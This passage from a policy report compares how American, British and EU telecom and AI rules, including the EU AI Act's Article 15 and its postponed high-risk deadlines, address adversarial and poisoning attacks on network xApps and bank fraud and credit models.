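American guidance comes closest to addressing these attacks by name. CISA's *ESF Open Radio Access Network Security Considerations* (2023), from a joint government and industry working group, discusses the security of xApps, rApps and machine learning in the radio network. The *Open RAN Security Report*, produced jointly by Australia, India, Japan and the United States, lists AI poisoning as an open challenge. Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet and the NTIA have both published the report. Operators are not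 required to follow either document.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes binding rules for American operators, but none specifically covers attacks on the machine learning models in their networks. In January 2025, after Chinese hackers had broken into several operators' networks, the FCC ruled that operators had a legal duty to secure their networks against unlawful access. It withdrew the ruling that November, preferring to rely on cooperation with the companies.

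The FCC's outage rules apply whatever the cause, but an attack has to disrupt a lot of service to trigger them. An operator generally has to report a wireless outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and could affect 900,000 user-minutes, for example 30,000 customers for half an hour. An attack that cut off a single cell with 50 phones would take 12.5 days to reach that total. A connection that only became slower might not count at all. The FCC presumes these reports are confidential, so the public might not hear about an attack even if the operator reported it.

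British law is broader. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 requires operators to identify and reduce the risk of "security compromises", which include anything that compromises a network's availability, performance or functionality. An attack that made a slicing controller deprive one group of customers of capacity would fit that definition, even though the act doesn't mention machine learning.

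The regulations that followed in 2022 require operators to run tests that simulate, as far as possible, the techniques an attacker might use. This requirement is a stronger basis for testing an xApp with false KPMs than anything in the April 2026 guidance for American banks. But the tests only have to be appropriate and proportionate, so an operator could argue that testing for break-ins is more urgent.

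A government code of practice gives more detailed advice on matters such as suppliers, monitoring and staff access. Operators don't have to follow it exactly, but the regulator, Ofcom, can ask them to explain why they haven't. Ofcom can fine an operator up to 10% of its relevant turnover for breaking the underlying duties.

In the EU, the NIS2 directive covers public telecom networks through each member state's law. Operators have to manage the risks to their systems, including those from suppliers, access rights and insecure software development. NIS2 mentions AI as a tool for detecting cyberattacks but doesn't list attacks on AI among the risks. If an incident causes or could cause severe disruption or financial loss, the operator has to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of it and a fuller notification within 72 hours. But the operator may never become aware of an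 attack on an xApp if the xApp seems to be working normally.

General duties aren't necessarily a weakness. ENISA's *AI/ML security in mobile telecommunication networks* (2024), slides from a forum held by the EU's cybersecurity agency, recommends applying traditional security controls first. Most of the attacks on xApps need a compromised cell or write access to the RIC's data, and ordinary security can prevent both. A specific rule is easier to justify for attacks that need neither, such as jamming the reward a controller learns from.

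### How the EU AI Act treats banks and phone networks

The EU AI Act names adversarial attacks, but the relevant article applies only to systems the act classes as high-risk. Most models that banks use against fraud and that operators use to run networks probably fall outside that class.

| System | Is it high-risk? |
|---|---|
| A model that scores payments for fraud | No |
| A model that scores a person's creditworthiness | Yes, in nearly all cases |
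| A face check that only confirms a customer's identity | No |
| An xApp that steers traffic or divides capacity | Probably not |
| A system that controls fire alarms in an operator's data centre | Probably yes |
| A detector that only looks for false KPMs | Probably not, because it serves cybersecurity |

The high-risk list includes AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. A model that scores card payments would probably fall outside the list even without the exception, since it doesn't assess whether anyone can repay a loan. The act therefore covers the kind of loan model that Cartella and colleagues attacked, but not the payment models in most of the other fraud experiments. It also leaves out the face checks that criminals have beaten at real banks.

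The act's list covers AI in phone networks when it serves as a "safety component" in managing critical digital infrastructure, which includes public telecom networks. According to the act's introductory text, such components directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity or people's health and safety, but the system can function without them. A fire alarm is a clear example, while traffic steering looks more like part of the network's normal operation.

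However, the act's formal definition also includes components whose failure endangers health and safety. A slicing controller that gave a hospital's equipment too little capacity could harm a patient. The introductory text helps courts interpret the definition but can't override it, so a controller that handles emergency or medical traffic is harder to classify than one that moves video viewers between cells.

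Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components, and inputs designed to cause model errors. The article doesn't set a maximum success rate for attacks or require adversarial training.

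A lender might therefore satisfy Article 15 without changing its model, for example by checking the stated condition of an applicant's current account against its own records. That would be sensible, because the check stops the false input however the model would respond to it.

Article 15 also requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs will feed back into later inputs. This requirement would be relevant to a network controller that calculates its reward from the same KPMs it uses to make decisions, but it applies only if the controller is high-risk.

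None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026 for the systems on the list, but amendments that year postponed them to December 2, 2027, largely because the technical standards for meeting them weren't ready. For AI in products already subject to EU safety rules, such as lifts, the date is now August 2, 2028.

Even then, a credit model that was on the market or in use before the deadline is covered only if its design later changes significantly. A lender that adopts a model in November 2027 could therefore keep using it without meeting Article 15. It is less clear how much retraining counts as a significant change, and lenders eventually have to retrain their models as their customers change.
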